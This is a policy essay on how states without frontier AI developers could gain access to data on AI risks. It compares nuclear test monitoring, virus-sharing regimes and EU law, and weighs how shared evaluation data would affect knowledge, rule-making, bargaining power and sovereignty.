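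Reports from the talks differ on how close a deal is. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's negotiator warned in September that polarisation could derail the agreement. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports that delegates later that month described the talks as slow but calm and said positions were converging. Negotiators had not decided, among other things, whether the annex would cover flu viruses.

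### What carries over to AI

131 seismic stations recorded North Korea's nuclear test even though the country had not agreed to be monitored. There are few similar ways to collect data on AI without the developer's cooperation. Outsiders can test a model that is on public sale, a government can check its own servers for intrusions, and satellite images can show the power supply of a large computing cluster. None of these methods would reveal a developer's internal test results or how many people ask its chatbot about malaria, because the developer makes and holds those records itself.

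The difference affects how quickly states learn of an event. In 2017, the CTBTO's members received a first analysis about an hour after the explosion. Services Australia first heard of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, from the company whose agent had caused it.

Shared measurements are also easier to trust when they come from many places. If one of 131 stations is faulty, analysts can see that its readings differ from the others. A table of chatbot use comes only from the company, so analysts cannot compare it with other sources in this way.

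AI models' answers are also harder to grade, because two evaluators can disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, whereas seismologists largely agree on how to calculate a magnitude. Rodgers and Bermudez note, however, that states have never agreed on a precise definition of a nuclear test, so nuclear monitoring also leaves some room for disagreement.

The CTBTO's way of distributing data would suit AI evaluation better than its way of collecting them. The CTBTO gives a small state the raw readings, a bulletin of analysed results and training, so the state can start with the bulletin and check the details as its staff become more expert. Government evaluators could share their tests of public models on the same terms, sending every member the full transcripts as well as the scores. Kenya's institute could then regrade the Swahili answers itself. The evaluators would need a firmer commitment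 to share than they have now.

Non-host states have less to bargain with over AI than poorer countries have in the virus dispute, because AI companies hold most of the data that other countries want, whereas poorer countries hold virus samples that companies in richer countries need. But non-host states do have some data that developers can use. Suppose that health ministries in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda contribute 5,000 Swahili health questions to a shared pool, with answers graded by local nurses. A developer could train a model on these questions, sell the improved model to the ministries' clinics, and never tell the ministries how often it still gives dangerous advice. The ministries might then keep their next 5,000 questions to themselves, as Indonesia did with its virus samples.

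The ministries could instead share the data only with developers that agree to report their Swahili test results and usage figures. Love's objection applies here too, because a developer that disliked the terms could hire its own Swahili-speaking nurses. As with audits, the ministries would probably have more leverage if they set their conditions together before buying a system.

The operator of such a pool should also have limited power to exclude people. When one user appealed against losing access to a data feed, GISAID's own compliance board reviewed the appeal and upheld GISAID's decision. The operator of an AI data pool that depended on developers' goodwill would have a similar reason to exclude an evaluator who embarrassed one of them. An outside body could hear appeals, and a second organisation could keep a copy of the data that are safe to duplicate, so that a dispute with one operator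 would not stop the research.

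## What the cases show about power between states

The table compares the cases by what data is shared and who controls it. The last column lists what a recipient needs to judge risk from the data.

| Case | Data shared | Holder | Recipients | Legal force | Who can cut access off | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Summary of published research | Whoever did the research | Everyone | None over companies | Companies, by not publishing | Little |
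| New Delhi usage pledge | Anonymised statistics | Companies that signed | Policymakers and researchers | Voluntary | Each company | A statistician |
| Trusted AI Commons | Testing tools and questions | Contributors | Everyone | Voluntary | Nobody, once users have copies | Engineers and native speakers |
| Digital Services Act | Internal records on risks in the EU | Very large services, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | Regulators and vetted researchers | Binding | National regulators and courts | Analysts, lawyers and security staff |
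| EU AI Act | Documents on models, and access to them | Developers | European Commission and its experts | Binding | The Commission, for everyone else | Specialist testers |
| Incident laws in California and the EU | Reports of serious harm | Developers | Californian or EU officials | Binding but narrow | The officials, for everyone else | Investigators |
| Claude Mythos | Use of the model | Anthropic | Selected institutes and companies | Voluntary, but subject to US orders | Anthropic or the US government | Specialist testers |
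| Kimi K3 | Model weights | Anyone with a copy | Everyone | Voluntary | Nobody, once users have copies | Specialist testers and many chips |
| Confidential audits | Internal records | Developers | Auditors, with a summary for the public | Contract | Each developer | Specialist auditors |
| Nuclear test-ban network | Readings from monitoring stations | CTBTO | Member states | A right of members, though the treaty is not in force | A state, but only for stations on its own soil | Seismologists |
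| Flu framework | Virus samples | National laboratories | WHO's network and vaccine makers | Contracts with companies | The country that has the virus | Laboratories |
| GISAID | Virus sequences | The database's operator | Registered users | Terms of use | The operator | Geneticists |

In most of the AI cases, the developer makes the record, holds the only copy and can stop sharing it. More revealing data also tends to reach fewer people. Anyone can read the UN panel's report, but only selected organisations could examine Mythos. Kimi K3 is an exception because Moonshot chose to give up control of the weights. The nuclear network is another, because its members built it together to watch each other.

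The cases differ most in legal force. The EU is the only non-host power in the table with a legal right to a developer's internal records. Other non-host states need permission from a company, a host state or the EU, and they can lose it suddenly, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

Whether sharing data would change the balance of power between states depends on the kind of power. Power can mean knowing the risks, setting rules that companies follow, bargaining with companies and host states, or building the technology. Data about risks could help a state a good deal with one of these and hardly at all with another. It could also make a state safer while leaving it further behind other states.

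### Knowing the risks

Shared data most directly helps governments learn about dangers, which they must do before they can respond. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Regulators cannot close this gap by spending. When Britain set up its AI institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. According to the paper, the major AI companies spend more than that in a week.

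Wilkinson and colleagues think governments will agree on serious international rules only after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl accident. They want channels for sharing information in place before then. Companies would open emergency lines to national governments and share information that doesn't affect national security or competition, such as their methods for explaining a model's behaviour.

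This exempts much of what the East African ministry wants to know. A company could call its Swahili failure rate or its number of Kenyan users competitive information and withhold both. The emergency lines would also run mainly through national AI institutes, which most countries do not have. Wilkinson and colleagues partly address this by proposing shared monitoring centres for states with less capacity. Waiting for a crisis also has a drawback. The Medicare breach led Australia to promise legislation, but it did not lead to an international agreement.

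One of their suggestions, that outsiders monitor a model through its public interface, needs nobody's permission. Financial regulators similarly watch a market before they inspect a bank. A regional centre could ask a chatbot the same 1,000 Swahili health questions every week. If the model normally gives dangerous answers to 4% of them, the centre should see about 40 a week, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 55. A jump to 80 after an update would be obvious within days, even if the company had announced nothing.

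One reason to expect little from shared knowledge is that host states have other sources. The United States may hold unreleased intelligence on the alleged Chinese nuclear test, and it knows which ciphers the AI companies have weakened. A shared pool of data would therefore narrow a small state's knowledge gap with the developers more than its gap with the United States. That would probably bother a defence ministry, but it may not bother a health ministry, which wants to protect patients regardless of what the United States knows.

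### Setting rules

Data should also help governments write better rules. Schwab and colleagues found that governments often require or recommend tests without saying what result would count as a pass. Singapore, for example, recommends reporting AI incidents above a certain severity but has not decided what that severity is. Governments could set such limits better if they could see results from many models.

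The survey by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the most detailed evidence on what states without frontier developers have done so far. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance in twenty jurisdictions, including France, Kenya and the EU as a whole. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI, adopted or published by 30 July, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Claude helped to extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. The team recorded that a jurisdiction had no rule only after completing the search there, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

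Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The share is lower for evaluation, where six of 136 provisions are binding.

Only two of the six provisions, one in the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, require developers to evaluate their own models. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes this duty, which contradicts their own count. Such duties are very rare outside the EU, but South Korea probably has one.

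The EU and South Korea also disagree about which models need the closest attention. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and South Korea adds two conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be in the EU's strictest class but outside South Korea's.

Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 let organisations assess themselves and only 30 allow for an independent evaluator. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. Many governments have therefore asked for assessments they have no right to read. They could change this in their own laws without waiting for a global data commons.

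The survey team chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the world. The survey's four areas are based partly on European law, which makes the EU look more complete. The survey also measured the rules as written, which can understate their force. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the team that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

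The survey also provides the main argument against the view that data gives states the power to make rules. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Better data would give the other ten bodies stronger reasons to act, but not the authority to do so.

#### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that formal authority would help middle powers much. He argues that if a European rule becomes a real burden, an American developer can ask the US government to step in. He also argues that Europe's data protection law spread because few politicians were paying attention at first, whereas everybody is now paying attention to AI. A country that uses its limited influence to restrain American companies for the world's benefit also has less left for its own interests.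 He recommends that these countries prepare for misuse of AI and for the damage it may do to their economies. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the states they studied already do roughly what Leicht recommends, because those states' rules mainly concern how people buy and use AI. Leicht's argument is also weaker against disclosure than against rules that change how companies build models, because handing over a test result costs a developer much less than retraining a model.

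Leicht anticipates part of this reply. He is unsure that Europe's transparency rules add much to California's SB 53. They may add little for an American citizen, but individual incident reports under SB 53 stay with Californian officials, so they do little for the German government. Leicht's own programme also depends on data, because a country that wants to protect its hospitals from AI-assisted hacking has to know which attacks the models can carry out.

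#### Whose risks the rules cover

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) focuses on countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been poor or on the margins of the world economy. Okolo and Raji argue that companies and governments in a few rich countries and China set the standards because those countries hold the computing power, researchers and money. In their view, other countries stay dependent because they adopt systems designed for somewhere else and have little say in the rules. Schwab and colleagues give the example of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, which no African state helped negotiate.

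The African Union's 2024 strategy names four groups of risks: environmental damage, system faults such as bias, wider social effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. These barely overlap with the four risks that companies must examine under the EU's Code of Practice, which include weapons and manipulation. If the EU shared every file it received under the code, African governments would learn a lot about pathogens but little about jobs or indigenous knowledge.

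Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as a solution, but Kenya and Nigeria still have only bills. Okolo and Raji accept that the African Union's strategy is only guidance, but regard it as a basis for binding regional rules. Such rules would be harder to ignore than Kenya's alone, because a company that disliked them would have to leave up to 55 countries instead of one.

States can also gain influence by hosting discussions. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has more say in AI governance than its technology would suggest, because it brings American, Chinese and Indian initiatives together on its own terms. A country that hosted a data pool might gain similar influence over what the pool collects.

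### Bargaining with companies and host states

A buyer can bargain better when it knows how well a product works. Suppose Kenya's health ministry needs an AI system to answer 500,000 questions a month and has two offers, one at $1 million a year and the other at $1.3 million. If it knows only the prices, it has no reason to pay more. If independent tests show that the cheaper system gives dangerous answers 4% of the time and the more expensive one 2%, the extra $300,000 would prevent 120,000 dangerous answers a year, or $2.50 for each one prevented. The ministry could pay the difference, or it could show the test results to the cheaper supplier and ask it to fix the system.

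The supplier will respond only if it wants the sale, so a poor country gains less from the same data than a rich one. Schwab and colleagues mention a way to use the EU's influence. A government could keep a database of AI incidents, sorted by the harms in the EU's code, and send it to the AI Office, which can investigate the developer. But the EU, as the stronger partner, decides what to pursue, and confidentiality rules might prevent the AI Office from telling the government what it found.

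#### Negotiated access

Woodward and Rogoyski think governments should negotiate access to frontier AI as they negotiate energy supplies. Under their proposal, a host state would publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt those allies' cyber defenders and offer some remedy to users who lose access. Shared test results would make such an agreement easier to enforce. In June 2026, foreign governments could not tell whether the flaw behind the American order was serious. If they had had the same evidence as Washington, they could at least have argued about how serious it was.

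A state that makes such a promise can break it. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being a close ally. Access can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American help with a huge AI campus. For these reasons, Woodward and Rogoyski want every country to have a fallback as well as an agreement.

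Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a choice that countries face between aligning with a host state and coordinating with other countries. According to the paper, alignment has merit because the next big advance in hacking ability will probably come from one of the two leading states, but the paper suggests that only coordination gives the countries facing this choice any real say.

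In practice, many countries align with the United States. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other materials for AI. The EU signed in late June 2026, the same month that the US government cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency from Mythos. Brookings says countries make such decisions because they have not built a comparable framework of their own.

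#### When secrecy helps a go-between

More open data could reduce some states' influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims about AI, which gives a role to countries that both find credible. South Korea, Singapore and India can mediate between them, certify systems or delay choosing a side. If everyone could inspect the evidence directly, the two powers would need intermediaries less.

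This is a fair warning for Singapore, but few states are in its position. Kenya has little to lose, because neither Washington nor Beijing depends on it to certify AI systems. A pool would also need a trusted host and trusted testers, so Singapore might lose its current role as a broker but gain a new one as host or tester.

### Building or replacing the technology

Knowing about a model's faults does not enable a country to build a better one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that covers one run today would cover only 7% of one in three years. Matching an existing model gets cheaper, because the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. A determined country can therefore build something like last year's model, but will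 have trouble catching up with the newest ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pursuing more limited forms of sovereignty, which they consider attainable for such states. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column is an inference from the cases above.

| What a state would control | Rough cost | How shared data would help |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Test results show which models are safe enough |
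| Its own data, with a legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and officials | Other countries' incidents show auditors where to look |
| Models adapted to national languages | Less than $10 million each | Records of real questions and past errors guide the adaptation |
| Its own testers and engineers | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Staff can practise on transcripts and compare their results |

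A country that runs other people's models mainly needs to choose well among them, so shared data is much more useful to it than to a country racing to build the most advanced models. Even the United States follows part of this advice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells its security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of the systems that run them.

Woodward and Rogoyski admit that, under this plan, attackers may use frontier models while a defender's fallback is a generation behind. The fallback could also become harder to get. In July, the US government reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights in their own countries, with enough hardware to run them. For Kimi K3, that hardware would be a large purchase, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve the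 model to users.

#### Joint development and safety as a public good

*Voice and Access in AI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers options for countries that don't lead in AI, from building models at home to structured access to models that others have built. In joint development, which falls between these, several states share the cost and control of a model. Leicht also thinks countries without frontier models should band together to build their own. He told Tom Reed in June that by default these countries will get all of the risk from AI and almost none of the benefit.

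Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Twenty countries could buy one together for $150 million to $250 million each, not including power, staff and replacements. But they would still have to import the chips. About 70% of the national AI projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

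Safety may be easier to develop jointly than a frontier model. Researchers at Oxford have examined AI safety as a global public good, which in economics means something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from anyone. A test result about dangerous malaria advice meets only the first condition, because a hundred ministries can use it at once but the developer can easily keep it from all of them. Publishing the result would give them all access, but each government would rather let someone else pay for the test. Members of a pool could deal with this by dividing the cost in proportion to national income, as CERN's members do.

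The public-good argument works best for everyday failures such as bad medical advice, which give no government a military advantage. It does not apply to unfixed flaws, because a state that finds one may prefer to exploit it.

*Voice and Access in AI* also proposes safety assurance as a way out of the restrictions that leading states place on dangerous technology. A country that can show it tests models well and keeps them secure gives a host state less reason to refuse access. ENISA's five-month wait suggests this may not be enough, though a country with no such record would presumably have even more difficulty getting access.

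#### Help that deepens dependence

Bradley McNeil, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argues in Tech Policy Press that the UN warns about the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting its rapid spread through those same companies. A country may have its own data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. The proposed Global AI Fund could increase this reliance if technology companies contribute computing power and models to it. The UN's own panel warned that a country relying on foreign AI risks "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit".

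McNeil criticises the panel for not recommending a redistribution of control. This is a little unfair, because the panel's mandate forbids recommendations. His wider point is harder to answer. A government that refuses the help avoids one form of dependence, but its hospitals and companies may still buy the same products privately.

Data about risks is less likely than free computing power to make its users dependent on the company that supplies it, because a ministry can read a transcript without buying anything from that company. But if countries can analyse the data only inside an enclave on Google's cloud, a pool meant to make them more independent would give them another reason to rely on Google.

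### How sharing could widen the gap

Everyone can gain from a pool of shared data, but the best-equipped users gain most. Suppose a pool releases 100,000 transcripts and one reviewer can grade 200 a day. An institute with 50 reviewers would finish in ten working days, while one with two reviewers would need 250, or about a year. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model.

The small institute could grade a random sample of 1,000 answers in two and a half days, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the failure rate. But it would probably miss a type of failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers and about ten times in the full set. Members could reduce this disadvantage by sharing their grades as well as the transcripts, although the small institute would then have to trust the large one's judgement.

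A host state could also control who can use the pool. If the servers were in the United States, an American order might bar foreign users, as happened with Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who found that states at the centre of a network can watch the traffic as well as cut it off. If Kenya's central bank kept searching the pool for flaws in one brand of payment software, anybody who could read the logs would guess that the bank used that software. Putting the pool in a non-host state would lower this risk, as would using an operator that kept no record of searches.

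Poorer countries can give up data and get little in return. Chatham House lists public data among the things a government might offer an American or Chinese company in exchange for advanced AI. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* counts harmful data extraction among the risks to Africa, which has 2% of the world's data centres. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Chinasa Okolo warns against corporate partnerships and prefers that poorer countries learn from each other.

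Kenya and Nigeria could follow her advice by exchanging methods for testing health advice in Swahili and Hausa. They would keep control of their questions and learn from each other's mistakes. But if companies never see examples of good Swahili answers, their chatbots may keep giving bad ones that harm patients. The two governments could license some of their questions for training in return for test results in both languages, and keep the rest secret.
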